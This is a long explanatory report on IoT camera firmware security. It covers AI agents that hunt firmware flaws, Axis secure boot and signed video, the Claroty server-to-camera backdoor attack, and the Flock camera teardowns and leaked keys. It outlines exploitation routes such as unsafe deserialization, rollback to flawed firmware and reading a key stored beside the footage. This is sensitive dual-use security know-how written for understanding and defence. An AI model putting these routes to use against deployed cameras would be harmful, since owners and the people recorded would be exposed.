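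FirmHive took an average of 2.3 hours and 17 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, to analyze each firmware image. That is expensive for a hobbyist but cheap compared with paying an expert for weeks of work. FirmHive ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, and current models would probably do better.

Agents are also examining the software meant to keep altered firmware out. *Mjolnir* (2026) analyzed the source code of firmware that a device's secure start-up depends on and found previously unknown flaws in projects already in use.

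Someone still has to check whether a reported flaw is real. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that found blank Bluetooth keys in a device's firmware and reported an encryption flaw. The researchers made it test the claim, and the device's behavior showed the agent was wrong. In another case, the agent asked them to buy equipment for recording Bluetooth traffic.

Researchers without the device can try to run its firmware on an ordinary computer, but camera software tends to stop when the hardware it needs is missing. One TP-Link camera's software waits forever for a small file that normally appears during start-up. In *FIRMCURE*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system whose agents diagnose and repair such problems, in this case by creating the file. It got services to respond on 19 of 21 firmware images. The team used it to reproduce ten known flaws and discover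 five new ones.

General-purpose agents are much worse at this. In *ReproBench* (2026), agents started from a CVE number and had to reproduce the flaw. They gathered information and analyzed the firmware well, but scored only 3.7 out of 20 at getting it to run. Hong and colleagues' agents had purpose-built tools, which probably explains most of the difference.

Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, used AI tools to find and test vulnerabilities in old Vivotek cameras. *Command Injection in Vivotek Legacy Firmware* (Cashdollar, 2026) lists 37 models affected by CVE-2026-22755, a command injection flaw. The name of an uploaded file can contain a command, which the camera runs with root access. The firmware checks the uploaded file only for fixed markers at its beginning and end. The AI tools helped to imitate these markers, which are much easier to fake than a digital signature.

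Akamai could not obtain one of the cameras, so it tested the attack on a computer set up to imitate one. Cashdollar thinks an attacker probably needs no login, because the firmware appears to come without passwords. The lack of a login requirement is less certain than the flaw itself, because owners may have set passwords and the imitation may differ from a real camera.

In a report on a related Vivotek flaw, Akamai notes that many of the affected models are no longer supported but are still widely used. AI tools make it faster to search such old firmware, which few researchers would have spent weeks on before. TP-Link and Wansview could send out an update when someone found a flaw in their firmware, but the owner of an unsupported camera has to keep it off the internet or replace it.

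## Signed updates and secure boot, as built by Axis

Visitors at DEF CON could edit a camera's firmware because the camera didn't check who had written it. Axis Communications, a Swedish company that sells cameras to businesses, schools and government agencies, includes that check in most of its products and has published how it works.

Axis combines signed updates with secure boot. With signed updates, a camera installs new firmware only if the firmware has a valid digital signature. But an attacker can also change the software without using the update function, for example by intercepting a camera on its way to the buyer and altering the part of the software that checks signatures (Axis, 2021). Secure boot protects against this by checking the signatures again every time the camera starts. Techzine reports another example from Axis, in which thieves rob a truck carrying 300 cameras and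 install a different operating system on them, but secure boot would prevent the cameras from starting.

Axis calls its firmware AXIS OS and has signed it since version 9.20.1. According to the company's hardening guide, most Axis devices also have secure boot.

### The chain from the chip to the file system

To sign a new version, Axis computes a hash of the firmware image, the complete file that goes onto the camera, and uses its private key to turn the hash into a signature. The camera has the matching public key and performs this check:

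Verify(public key, hash of image, signature) = valid or invalid

The camera computes the hash itself from the image it has received, so the old signature doesn't fit an altered image.

Axis uses a method called RSA. An RSA public key contains a large number *n*, which is the product of two secret prime numbers, and a smaller number *e*. The private key contains a number *d* that anyone who knows the two primes can easily compute. Leaving out some padding, the signature *s* of a hash *h* is

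*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The camera accepts the signature if *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*. Forging one is hard because nobody knows a practical way to find the two primes from *n* when *n* is large enough.

The signature check is useless if an attacker can replace the public key with their own, so the first key must be stored where nobody can change it. Axis (2026) describes a boot ROM, permanent memory inside the main chip that holds the trusted public keys and the program that checks signatures. Many chips save space by storing only a 32-byte hash of the public key. They keep the full key in flash storage, and the boot ROM accepts it only if its hash matches the stored one.

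When an Axis camera starts, each stage checks the next:

1. The boot ROM checks the bootloader.
2. The bootloader checks the kernel.
3. The kernel starts only after that check, and the root file system has to pass one too.

If any check fails, the camera stops booting. An attacker who alters the kernel can't disable the check that would detect the change, because the bootloader performs it before the kernel runs. Disabling that check would require altering the bootloader, which the boot ROM would then reject.

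The program also has to run exactly what it checked. If a bootloader checked the kernel in flash storage and then read it from there again to run it, an attacker could replace the flash chip with a device that supplies the genuine kernel the first time and an altered one the second. The bootloader avoids this by copying the kernel into its own memory, then checking and running that copy.

### Installing an update and undoing it

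According to Axis' *Firmware management API*, a manual for programmers, a camera refuses a firmware file sent by an administrator if the file has no valid signature, is for a different model, or is a version Axis has revoked.

A camera that can undo an update needs room for two copies of its firmware, usually in separate sections of flash storage called partitions. The camera installs the new version in the spare partition, so a power cut during installation doesn't damage the version in use. Axis calls the two copies the active and the inactive firmware.

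The camera then restarts with the new version, which remains provisional until confirmed. By default, the camera confirms it automatically once it has finished starting. If the new version isn't confirmed within 10 minutes, or if the power fails before confirmation, the camera goes back to the old version and settings.

An administrator can also set a longer time limit and confirm the update by hand. If an update leaves the camera running but cuts it off from the network, nobody can confirm the update, so the camera restores the old version without a site visit.

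The camera can only go back one version, because it deletes the inactive copy when the next update begins. Until then, an administrator can restore the old version even after confirming the new one. An attacker with an administrator's login might do the same to bring back a flaw that the last update fixed. Owners can prevent this by deleting the inactive copy once they are satisfied with the update.

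### Rollback protection

A signature shows only that the manufacturer issued a firmware version, so an old version still passes the check even if it has a flaw that was later fixed. Manufacturers therefore need a separate defense against rollback, in which an attacker installs an old version to bring back such a flaw.

One common defense against downgrades to old firmware is a counter in the chip. Suppose each release has a security number that is part of the signed image, and a camera's counter stands at 7. An attacker tries to install a genuine release numbered 5, which has a known flaw. The signature check succeeds because the manufacturer signed that release, but the camera rejects the image because 5 is less than 7. Changing the 5 to a 7 would change the image's hash and invalidate the signature. The attacker can't lower the counter either, because it consists of fuses that the chip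 can blow but not restore.

The counter can prevent a camera from undoing a bad update. If the camera raised the counter to 8 as soon as it installed version 8, it could not go back to version 7 when version 8 failed to start. It should therefore raise the counter only after the new version is confirmed. Manufacturers also have reason to increase the security number only when they fix a dangerous flaw, since every increase blocks older versions that a customer may need for compatibility with other equipment.

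Axis normally lets owners install older firmware versions if they also reset the camera to its factory settings, but it has restricted this when fixing flaws in secure boot. In September 2024, for example, it fixed CVE-2024-7784, which affected cameras with several different main chips. According to Axis, an updated camera can be downgraded only to the newest release of each older version line that Axis still maintains.

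Axis' *Security advisories* list the fixed releases as 12.0.91, 11.11.109 and 10.12.252. A rule against installing any lower version number would have blocked the last two on a camera running 12.0.91. Separate security numbers would produce the published behavior if, for example, all three fixed releases had the number 7 and the unfixed ones had 6. Axis doesn't explain in its notices which mechanism its cameras use.

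An attacker may skip the installer and write an old version of the software directly to the flash chip. Because the old version's signature is still valid, a camera that compares versions only during installation would start it. The camera therefore has to compare versions at start-up as well.

### Private keys that stay in hardware

Cameras also need private keys, for example to prove their identity to other equipment. Unlike TP-Link with the Tapo C200, Axis gives each camera a separate key and stores it in what the company calls a secure keystore.

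The keystore can be a separate security chip or an isolated area of the main processor called a trusted execution environment (TEE). When the camera needs a signature, the main software sends the data to the keystore, which computes the signature and returns it, so the private key never leaves the keystore.

Axis writes that the keystore prevents attackers from extracting keys even after a break-in. However, an attacker with root access may be able to use a key without copying it, by sending requests to the keystore just as the genuine software does, and so pose as the camera for as long as the access lasts. The protection still limits the damage, because the attacker can no longer use the key once their access is removed.

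A TEE is also less reliable against someone with physical access to the camera. Oesch and colleagues cite two older attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, that broke into TEEs by manipulating the processor's power management until the processor made errors. Both attacks targeted particular products and don't show that Axis' cameras are vulnerable, but they are a good reason for a manufacturer to say which physical attacks it has tested.

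The keystore also protects the camera's settings. Axis encrypts the writable part of flash storage with a key that is different on every camera and changes with every software update. This prevents someone who removes the chip from a stolen camera from reading the owner's Wi-Fi password, which a researcher was able to do on the V380 Pro. The encryption also makes it impractical to write a chosen setting to the chip. However, the encryption method, AES-XTS, doesn't detect changes, so an attacker could scramble some of the data or restore an older copy made since the last update.

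### Remote attestation

Secure boot stops altered software from starting, but it gives other machines on the network no evidence that the check took place. Remote attestation lets a server verify what software a device has started.

A common version uses a security chip with a register, a small memory that software can add to but not set freely. Before each stage of start-up runs, the stage before it updates the register:

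new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

A change to any stage gives a different final value. The server checks the device by sending it a random number. The security chip signs the final value together with that number, and the server compares the value with the one it expects. The random number prevents an attacker from recording a valid answer and reusing it later.

A value signed by a security chip would have strengthened Verkada's comparison of firmware hashes after the 2021 break-in, because malware could not have forged it as long as the first stages of start-up were genuine. But the register records only what the camera loaded at start-up, so malware that gets in later through a flaw in a running program doesn't change it.

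Attestation can also help protect AI models. Oesch and colleagues describe a server that sends a device its model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the device has proved that it is in an approved state. They warn that checking the main processor does not verify the state of an attached accelerator, which does most of an AI camera's detection work.

Axis' white paper describes two narrower proofs. The first is a certificate, installed in each camera at the factory, that proves Axis made the camera. A company can require this proof before a camera connects to its network, which keeps out a fake camera plugged into the same socket. The second, which the paper calls "attestation", proves that a camera's video-signing key is in that particular camera's hardware.

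### Signed video

Axis cameras use that key to sign their recordings, so that a court can check whether anyone has edited them. Axis has published the code for this feature, which has been on by default since AXIS OS 13.0.

Compressed video consists of short groups of frames. Each group starts with a complete picture, and most of the other frames record only changes. The camera hashes every frame in a group and combines the hashes with details such as its serial number and software version. It signs the result and stores the signature in the video stream.

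Axis includes the hash of the next group's first frame in each signature. This exposes the removal of a whole group along with its signature, which would go unnoticed if each group were signed separately. If someone cuts out the second of three groups, the first group's signature no longer matches the frame that follows it. The separate frame hashes also show which frames are still intact, so damage to one frame doesn't make the whole recording useless as evidence.

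The signature covers the video only from the moment the camera signs it. If an attacker controls the camera's software and changes the picture before then, the camera signs the false picture, so signed video depends on secure boot and on the security of the running software. The camera also signs the video if someone holds a photograph in front of the lens. Signing doesn't encrypt the video, so anyone who obtains a signed recording can watch it.

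### What a valid signature doesn't prevent

Signing firmware does not stop anyone from reading it, as the Arlo camera showed, and the encryption that Axis describes covers only the writable part of flash storage. A company that wants to keep an on-device model secret has to encrypt the model as well as sign the firmware.

Secure boot also leaves the writable area unchecked, and Axis acknowledges that the configuration "remains unprotected". Anyone who gets administrator access to a running camera can change settings, add accounts or install an app, and these changes survive a restart. A factory reset removes them, along with any apps the owner has added. Secure boot makes the reset trustworthy because the software performing it is genuine. On a camera without secure boot, altered firmware could show that a reset had happened without performing one.

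The most serious gap is that a signature check confirms Axis wrote a program but doesn't detect flaws in it. The August 2026 edition of Axis' *Security advisories* lists 20 flaws in AXIS OS with CVE numbers from 2025. Ten involve the system for installing and running apps, where a malicious app could often gain more privileges than it should have.

On November 17, 2026, CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, warned of a flaw in AXIS OS that lets attackers run their own code remotely. According to *Vulnérabilité dans Axis OS* (2026), the flaw, CVE-2026-119618, affects every version from 6.50.5.10 onward. Axis had published a temporary workaround and promised a fix within weeks. Until owners apply one or the other, their cameras run software that has a valid signature but is open to this attack.

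### How Claroty reached cameras through their management server

In 2025, Noam Moshe of the security company Claroty found a way to take over Axis cameras without altering their firmware or forging a signature. Moshe started with the Windows software that companies use to manage many cameras. Claroty's *Turning Camera Surveillance on its Axis* explains the attack, and Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* reports that the company presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August.

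The central flaw, CVE-2025-30023, has a severity of 9.0 out of 10. Axis' management programs send each other structured messages, which the receiving program turns into objects (bundles of data and functions). The server let the sender choose what type of object to create, a mistake called unsafe deserialization. Some types run commands as they are created, so an attacker could use one to make the server run any program. A safe server creates only the types it expects.

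The flaw required a login (GCVE, 2025). But Moshe also found that an older connection method, meant as a fallback, had one address on the server that could be reached without a login. An attacker who combined this second flaw, CVE-2025-30026, with the first could take complete control of the server without a password.

Claroty's researchers needed no further flaw to get from the server to the cameras, because the server manages them. Axis lets administrators install apps on their cameras and publishes tools for writing them. The researchers wrote an app containing a backdoor and used the server to install it. The cameras' secure boot was still working, but it did not block the app because the firmware was unchanged. Requiring signed apps would have helped only if the attacker, who by then had administrator powers, could not turn the requirement off.

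Claroty found more than 6,500 servers that exposed the vulnerable protocol to the internet, almost 4,000 of them in the United States. Each could manage hundreds or thousands of cameras. Axis released new versions of its management programs that fixed the flaws, and said it knew of no attacks that exploited them. As in the GeoVision break-ins, taking the servers off the public internet would have protected them from outsiders even before the fix.

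Management software is still a weak point. In November 2026, Axis published a new group of flaws, listed in CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Axis* (2026). One of them, CVE-2026-13312, affects the company's video management software and has a severity score of 9.9.

### Mistakes in the start-up code

The programs that check signatures can have flaws too. In July 2023, Axis had two consultants from the security company NCC Group examine the bootloader of one of its dome cameras, with access to the source code. NCC Group (2023) reports that the normal start-up path checked signatures correctly but that less-used paths did not. The consultants found weaknesses in the code for starting over a network cable, in error handling and in support for a type of hardware connection that the camera didn't use. Some of these weaknesses might have let an attacker bypass secure boot, though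 the attacker would probably have needed physical access to the camera.

Over the following year, Axis announced three ways around its secure boot.

| Flaw | Who found it | Kind of mistake | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-21414 | NCC Group | Writing past the end of reserved memory | October 2023 |
| CVE-2023-5553 | Axis | Faulty permission check | November 2023 |
| CVE-2024-7784 | Axis | Not disclosed | September 2024 |

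The kinds of mistake are taken from GCVE (2023), which catalogs the two older flaws. According to Axis' advisory, the version that fixed CVE-2023-21414 still contained CVE-2023-5553. Three bypasses in a year are a lot for a protection that everything else depends on, but they also show that Axis was testing its secure boot. Axis restricted downgrades after each fix because an attacker could otherwise have reinstalled a signed version with the flaw.

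Axis could fix these flaws with updates, so they must have been fixable in the replaceable part of the start-up code. A mistake in the boot ROM is much worse because updates can't replace that code. In April 2018, the security researcher Katherine Temkin published such a flaw, CVE-2018-6242, in NVIDIA's Tegra chips, including the one in the Nintendo Switch console. The chips' boot ROM had a recovery mode that accepted messages over USB. One kind of message set how much data the chip copied, and the boot ROM did not limit the amount. An attacker could use an oversized copy to overwrite the memory that determined what the processor ran next, and so run their own code before any signature check.

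NVIDIA could fix the flaw in chips it had not yet made, but not in those already in devices. The attack required a USB connection, and the attacker had to repeat it after each restart because the chip still checked its flash storage during a normal start. This makes the flaw hard to exploit on a camera mounted high on a wall, but not on a camera with such a chip that someone has bought to study its software.

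CISA's September 2026 advisory ICSA-26-251-01 describes a simpler problem, a hard-coded password in the CareCam Pro's bootloader. Bootloaders often have a command line where technicians can change start-up parameters or load other software. Signing this bootloader would not have helped, because the password is part of the manufacturer's own program, so the signature would be valid. The manufacturer should have removed the command line from finished products, or at least given each camera a different password.

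### Signing keys that have to last as long as the camera

A camera can't replace the public key in its boot ROM, unlike a website, which can replace its keys every few months. Axis says it updates each long-term version of AXIS OS for about five years, but cameras can stay installed for much longer. The key has to withstand any attack that becomes possible while the camera is installed.

In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit RSA challenge number, finding its two secret primes. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that the record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until that month. An AI agent adapted existing software to run on idle graphics processors. Weis said many organizations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

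By a rough estimate from the usual formula for the best known factoring method, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as breaking an 896-bit key. A well-funded attacker could manage that. Breaking a 2048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much work as breaking an 896-bit key, by the same estimate. The record is therefore a serious problem for devices with 1024-bit signing keys, but not for those with 2048-bit keys unless someone finds a better method or builds a large quantum computer, which could break RSA keys of either length.

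Axis' white paper lists 2048-bit and 4096-bit RSA keys among those that identify individual cameras, but it doesn't give the length of the key that signs AXIS OS. The signing key is a more valuable target because breaking it would let an attacker produce firmware that every camera trusting it accepts, while breaking an identity key only lets an attacker impersonate one camera. The manufacturer also could not withdraw the signing key from a boot ROM.

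Manufacturers can prepare for this by choosing a longer key than they need today, or by storing several keys in the chip and blowing a fuse to retire one that is no longer safe. They can also use signatures based only on hashes, which don't depend on factoring and which quantum computers are not expected to break. These signatures are larger, but a camera has to check only a few when it starts. Manufacturers have to make all of these decisions before they order the chips. Keys used by later stages are easier to change, because an update signed with the old key can contain a new one.

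### The owner's right to change the software

Secure boot stops everyone except the manufacturer, including the camera's owner, from changing the firmware. Volunteer projects such as OpenIPC and Thingino write replacement firmware for some cameras. It can let a camera work without its vendor's cloud and provide security fixes after the vendor stops issuing them. Such firmware would be useful to owners of the unsupported Vivotek cameras, but it can't run on any camera whose secure boot accepts only the manufacturer's signature.

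The dispute is older than AI cameras. In 2007, the Free Software Foundation published version 3 of its General Public License, which covers many free programs and requires manufacturers of consumer products containing them to give buyers whatever they need to install modified versions. The Linux kernel, which most cameras use, has kept version 2, which has no such explicit rule.

Manufacturers can reply that a camera can't tell an owner from a thief, or from someone who opened the box before delivery. Axis (2021) concedes that secure boot reduces flexibility. As an exception, Axis can issue a certificate, with the owner's agreement, that lets one camera run special firmware. The certificate is tied to the camera's serial number and chip, so an attacker can't use it on another unit. This works well for testing, but it doesn't answer the objection, because only Axis can issue the certificate,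 and an owner has no alternative if Axis dislikes their plans.

Apps are another partial solution because they let an owner add functions to an Axis camera without changing the signed firmware. However, an app can't replace a flawed kernel or web server, and Claroty's backdoor shows that attackers can add functions this way too.

Other devices give the owner more control. Many PCs let their owners add their own keys for secure boot. Some Android phones let the owner install another operating system after erasing the stored data, and then display a warning at start-up. A camera could also accept the owner's key, but only after requiring an administrator's login and physical access and deleting all recordings and existing keys. The login requirement would stop a thief who had only physical access from adding a key.

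An attacker who intercepts a new camera could still add a key before the buyer sets a password, and most cameras have no screen to display a warning. Remote attestation would help, because the altered software would give a different value when the buyer's phone app or network checked the camera.

When a manufacturer ends support, it could release a final signed update that lets owners add their own keys. Publishing the private signing key instead would let cameras run independent firmware immediately, but it would also let criminals sign malware for every camera still in use.

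## Flock license plate cameras, opened and copied

Flock Safety is a US company whose cameras photograph passing vehicles so that police can search for them by license plate. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* reports that Flock's plate readers are in more than 12,000 communities. They typically stand unguarded on poles beside public roads. In September 2026, hackers took one down, copied most of its storage and passed the copy to a nonprofit, which published it.

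The Flock camera is similar to a smartphone. According to Qualcomm (2020), which makes the camera's processor, Flock built its prototypes around ordinary phones. The finished camera runs Android, sends data over the mobile network and accepts remote software updates.

### What Gaines found in 2025

Security researcher Jon Gaines studied Flock plate readers, gunshot detectors and AI computing boxes bought on second-hand marketplaces. His white paper *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, published on November 5, 2025, reports 45 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVE numbers.

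Sources give different counts of the vulnerabilities. In May 2025, Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* listed four kinds of weakness that the company had submitted to the public catalog. The campaign site Have I Been Flocked's *Has Flock Been Hacked?* criticizes Flock for registering only four CVEs, but it seems to have counted kinds of weakness. SimeonOnSecurity's personal blog post *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation’s Largest Private Surveillance Network* lists seven CVE numbers that match those four kinds.

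| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Flock Safety | Kinds of weakness that Flock submitted in May 2025 |
| 7 | SimeonOnSecurity | CVE numbers that match those four kinds |
| 15 | SimeonOnSecurity | CVE numbers the blog lists by device |
| 22 | Gaines | CVE numbers assigned to findings in the white paper |
| 45 | Gaines | All findings in the white paper |
| 51 | SimeonOnSecurity | Findings the blog attributes to the same white paper |

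The gap between 45 and 51 is unexplained. Both sources give 22 CVE numbers, so the six extra findings may come from a later edition or from splitting some findings in two. Gaines's own figure of 45 is safer to use, but it counts flaws across several products, including gunshot detectors, not just plate cameras.

Two of the CVE-numbered flaws weaken the start-up checks of the Bravo, a box that runs neural networks on camera video. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59404 Detail* (2025) records that Flock ships the Bravo with an unlocked bootloader. The entry for CVE-2025-59408 in MITRE's CVE catalog (2025) records that secure boot is off.

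Each flaw removes a different one of the signature checks that Axis uses. Without secure boot, the chip doesn't check the bootloader. The bootloader's check of the operating system is called Verified Boot on Android. A locked bootloader won't start an altered system, while an unlocked one will, which lets developers test their own software. Flock sold the Bravo with its bootloader unlocked.

Flock would have to both lock the bootloader and turn on secure boot. Locking the bootloader alone would not stop an attacker from replacing it, because the chip would not check the replacement. If Flock only turned on secure boot, the chip would accept Flock's genuine bootloader, which would then start whatever system the attacker had installed. An attacker who controlled a Bravo's firmware could, for example, make the device ignore a particular car.

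CISA scored the missing secure boot 7.3 out of 10, assuming that an attacker could exploit it over a network. The score is probably too high, because the catalog entry doesn't describe a network attack and rewriting firmware normally takes a cable. Antipov (2026) writes in *Хакеры физически вскрыли камеру Flock и достали ключ шифрования* that Gaines also found the bootloader unlocked and secure boot disabled on two plate cameras, the Falcon and the Sparrow. The two catalog entries name only the Bravo.

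### Flock's reply, and what it takes to reach a street camera

Flock Safety (2025) answered the white paper the next day. It said exploiting the flaws would require physical access to a device and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware". It also said customers did not need to do anything, since Flock owns and maintains the devices, and promised fixes through hardware and software updates. In May, the company had described the weaknesses it knew about at the time as low in severity and had seen no need to repair cameras already installed.

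Requiring physical access protects these cameras much less than it protects a server in a locked room. Flock pointed out in May that the devices usually hang several feet above normal height, but people have been taking them down. A police bulletin quoted in 404 Media's *the government is monitoring anti flock tiktok and instagram accounts* describes an Instagram user who posts daily videos of doing so. Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software*, reports several arrests across the country and one police department that put up a 3D-printed decoy to catch vandals. Gaines didn't need to take a camera down, because the devices were for sale.

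The argument about inside knowledge has also weakened, because once someone publishes how a device is built, others don't have to work it out themselves. CEHRP (2022) published a teardown of an older Flock camera three years before the white paper, and Qualcomm's article names the exact processor module.

Flock is right that physical attacks are hard to scale, though. Mirai infected 64,500 devices in 20 hours, while someone on a ladder can take only one camera at a time and risks arrest, and the company should notice when the camera stops reporting. A physical attack threatens the whole fleet only if the opened camera contains something that works on other cameras, such as a shared password or key. The weaknesses Flock itself reported in May included hard-coded credentials.

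Contrary to Flock's claim, at least one flaw can be exploited without touching the camera. SimeonOnSecurity lists CVE-2025-59403, in which an app on the cameras offers administrative functions without a login to anyone on the same network. The cameras connect over a mobile network, however, so strangers on the internet normally can't reach them.

### The Condor feeds open on the internet

Flock also makes the Condor, a camera that can turn and zoom and is designed to follow people. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* found at least 60 Condors that anyone could open in a web browser, without a password or physical access. A visitor could watch live, download 30 days of recordings, read the logs and change the settings.

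The technologist Benn Jordan discovered the exposure, and he and Gaines found many of the cameras through a search engine for internet-connected devices. A 404 Media reporter confirmed it by standing under one of the cameras in Bakersfield, California, and watching its live feed on a phone. Other feeds showed children on a playground and a man on rollerblades whom two cameras recorded minutes apart. Antipov writes of hundreds of open cameras, but the people who found them would commit only to 60.

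In a reply that 404 Media later read out on its podcast, Flock said that a debug interface had been "temporarily accessible" and that this was an isolated configuration mistake. The company added that the video was comparable to what anyone could see from a public road. That is partly true of the live video, but a passer-by can't zoom in from a pole, look back through the past month's footage or change the camera's settings.

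Requiring a login or keeping the debug interface off the internet would have prevented the exposure. Flock could also have found the open cameras first by searching for its own products on the same search engine. Secure boot and encrypted storage would not have helped, because the cameras were running genuine software that served the video.

### The camera taken down in 2026

The hackers who took down the plate camera call themselves stegan0gram. They made what Cox describes as a near-complete copy of its storage and gave it to 404 Media and Distributed Denial of Secrets, a nonprofit that publishes leaked data. The nonprofit shared it with WIRED. 404 Media and WIRED analyzed it together and published their findings on September 16, 2026, the same day the nonprofit put the data online.

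TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) stresses that nobody broke into Flock's cloud. That matters for judging the damage because the cloud holds far more data than any one camera. In Alpharetta, Georgia, for example, more than 2,000 agencies could search the city's Flock records.

Flock has advertised on-device encryption, but the hackers found that several of this camera's storage partitions were unencrypted. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of these contained an encryption key, which unlocked another section holding much of the camera's video and many of its still images. SimeonOnSecurity places that section in an encrypted container inside the same partition as the key, but in both accounts, anyone who copied the storage got the key and the section it unlocked.

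Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted, and the published accounts don't describe its contents. The encryption probably held because Android usually protects its main data partition with a key tied to a secret inside the processor, which a copy of the storage doesn't include. If so, the camera encrypted this storage soundly but used useless encryption for its footage.

### What the camera recorded

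The hackers recovered 27,321 silent video clips of one or two seconds each, or 8 to 15 hours in total. Separate logs cover about 21 days, spread over several periods, during which the camera photographed roughly 50,200 vehicles and produced about 1.6 million images.

The camera recorded about 3,300 vehicles on a typical day and 4,454 on the busiest, according to passages of the investigation reprinted in Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026). The 50,200 vehicles logged over 21 days average only about 2,400 a day, presumably because some of those days were incomplete. Most vehicles set off a burst of about 28 pictures at different exposures, and some set off more than 100. The camera then chose the useful frames, cropped them and sent them to Flock.

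In May 2025, Flock had said that someone with physical access to a camera would not get footage, because data stayed on the device only briefly after upload to the cloud. The 27,321 clips would be about eight days of traffic, assuming 3,300 vehicles a day and one clip per vehicle. Flock could argue that its statement covered only uploaded data and that the camera never uploaded these clips. According to the logs, the camera also failed to save a picture more than 27,000 times because its storage was full, which is hard to reconcile with prompt deletion.

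According to SimeonOnSecurity, the released files include the camera's imagery, the key to decrypt it, and the camera's GPS position. The hackers wanted to expose a surveillance company, but anyone who downloads the files may now be able to see which cars passed one spot in a Milwaukee suburb.

### The detection software and the neural networks

The camera runs about 20 apps written by Flock. Together they detect motion, take pictures, classify what is in them, upload the results and install updates. The classification software detects vehicles, license plates, bicycles and people. For each person it detects, it records their position in the picture and a confidence score.

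Antipov reports that WIRED ran the recovered models on all 27,321 clips. The models detected people in 11 clips (0.04 percent), all on motorcycles. The low count reflects the camera's position over a road more than the software's capabilities. The plate detector sometimes picked out bumper stickers and dealers' frames, and once an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's bag. The investigation found no sign of face recognition in use. Arntz (2026) argues in *Flock cameras are tracking people as well as cars* that repeated sightings of a car can expose its driver's routine even without face recognition.

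WIRED ran the neural networks, so they must have been in the data that the hackers copied. They are very probably in the public download too, because the nonprofit that published the data also gave WIRED its copy, and the download includes the system partition with all of Flock's apps. Confirming this would take a list of the model files in the published version.

The hackers probably did not get Flock's most valuable model. The networks on the camera find a plate in the picture, but Flock's servers, which the hackers never reached, appear to read its characters and recognize the make of the car. The hackers do have a set of detectors, which a rival could reuse or someone could study to design a plate frame that the camera overlooks. The Wyze case shows how researchers read such a model once they have the file.

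### An old Android and a shared credential

The security researcher Micah Lee downloaded the data on the day it came out. *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials* (Lee, 2026) reports that the camera ran Android 8.1, a 2017 version that Google stopped supporting in 2021. The camera's last security fixes were from June 2018, and its kernel was from 2017.

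Flock built this firmware on June 5, 2025, so the company was still updating the camera. It was putting new versions of its own apps on an operating system that was missing seven years of fixes. Flock may have had little choice about staying on Android 8.1, because a newer version needs drivers for the camera's processor, and chip makers stop writing drivers for old chips. But Google kept fixing Android 8.1 until 2021, and the camera didn't have those fixes either.

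Lee names two known flaws that the camera probably has, one in the graphics driver and one in the kernel's network code, but had no camera to test them on. Both flaws help only an attacker who is already running a program on the camera. They would turn limited access, such as control of one app, into root access. SimeonOnSecurity therefore goes too far in arguing that the flaws disprove Flock's defense because neither requires physical access.

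More worrying, 19 of the 20 apps share code that contains a hard-coded credential. A camera uses this credential to request its own login from Flock's server, and identifies itself by its MAC address. Like a Dahua serial number, that address was never meant to be secret. Lee infers that someone with the credential could obtain the login of any Flock camera. Lee did not test this because connecting to the servers that way would be illegal.

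If Lee is right, this secret makes one stolen camera a risk to all the others. Someone impersonating a camera might, for instance, report cars that were never there, though nobody has shown that Flock's servers would accept such reports. Flock could prevent this by giving each camera a separate key in protected hardware, as Axis does, and by refusing requests from missing cameras.

### Flock's statement and the months since

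Flock told the two news organizations that it takes security seriously and had received no report through its vulnerability disclosure process. It said it did not have enough detail to assess the claims. It also warned that removing and tampering with its cameras is illegal.

The warning is correct, and a company can fairly ask for technical details before it comments on them. But Flock could tell which Android version it had built in June 2025 without a report from the hackers, and it had received reports from Gaines earlier that year. In its May alert, Flock promised to deal with hard-coded credentials, partly through remote updates, but the copied firmware, which dates from a month later, still contained one. Lee's findings don't show whether Flock had fixed the particular credentials that Gaines reported.

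Lawmakers reacted more to the cameras' surveillance than to their security. On the day the investigation appeared, two members of Congress announced the No FLOCK Act, which would use highway funding to push states to restrict plate readers. Arntz's *Proposed anti-Flock bills could spell trouble for license plate readers* (2026) reported on October 5 that two groups of lawmakers had introduced bills since late September.

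### When the key is next to the data

Encryption does not remove the need to keep something secret. It replaces a large secret, the footage, with a small one, the key:

scrambled footage = Encrypt(key, footage)

footage = Decrypt(key, scrambled footage)

A longer key or a better encryption method would not have helped Flock, because the thief could read the key from a file and did not need to guess it or break the encryption. Guessing a 256-bit key could take up to 2^256 attempts, which no computer can make.

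In 2025, Gaines found that one of Flock's apps contained a private key in a password-protected file, along with the file's password. Verkada made a similar mistake when it encrypted a password on a server that had permission to decrypt it.

Engineers keep making this mistake because a camera has to start by itself. Nobody is at the pole to type a passcode after a restart, as a phone's owner would, so whatever the camera needs to decrypt its storage must already be on the device or arrive over the network.

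The usual solution is to encrypt the key with a secret that is built into the processor and that software cannot read. A copy of the storage then contains only the encrypted key, which is useless without that secret. This works only with secure boot, because otherwise an attacker can install altered software and use it to have the processor decrypt the key. On a device with an unlocked bootloader and no secure boot, like the Bravo, anyone who rewrote the firmware could have obtained even a well-hidden key.

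A server can hold the key instead and release it only after remote attestation. The company can then refuse to send the key to a stolen camera, but a camera that restarts without a connection can't unlock its storage. Some devices, such as payment terminals, erase their keys when someone opens the case. A street camera that did this would also lose its stored footage during every repair and in some accidents.

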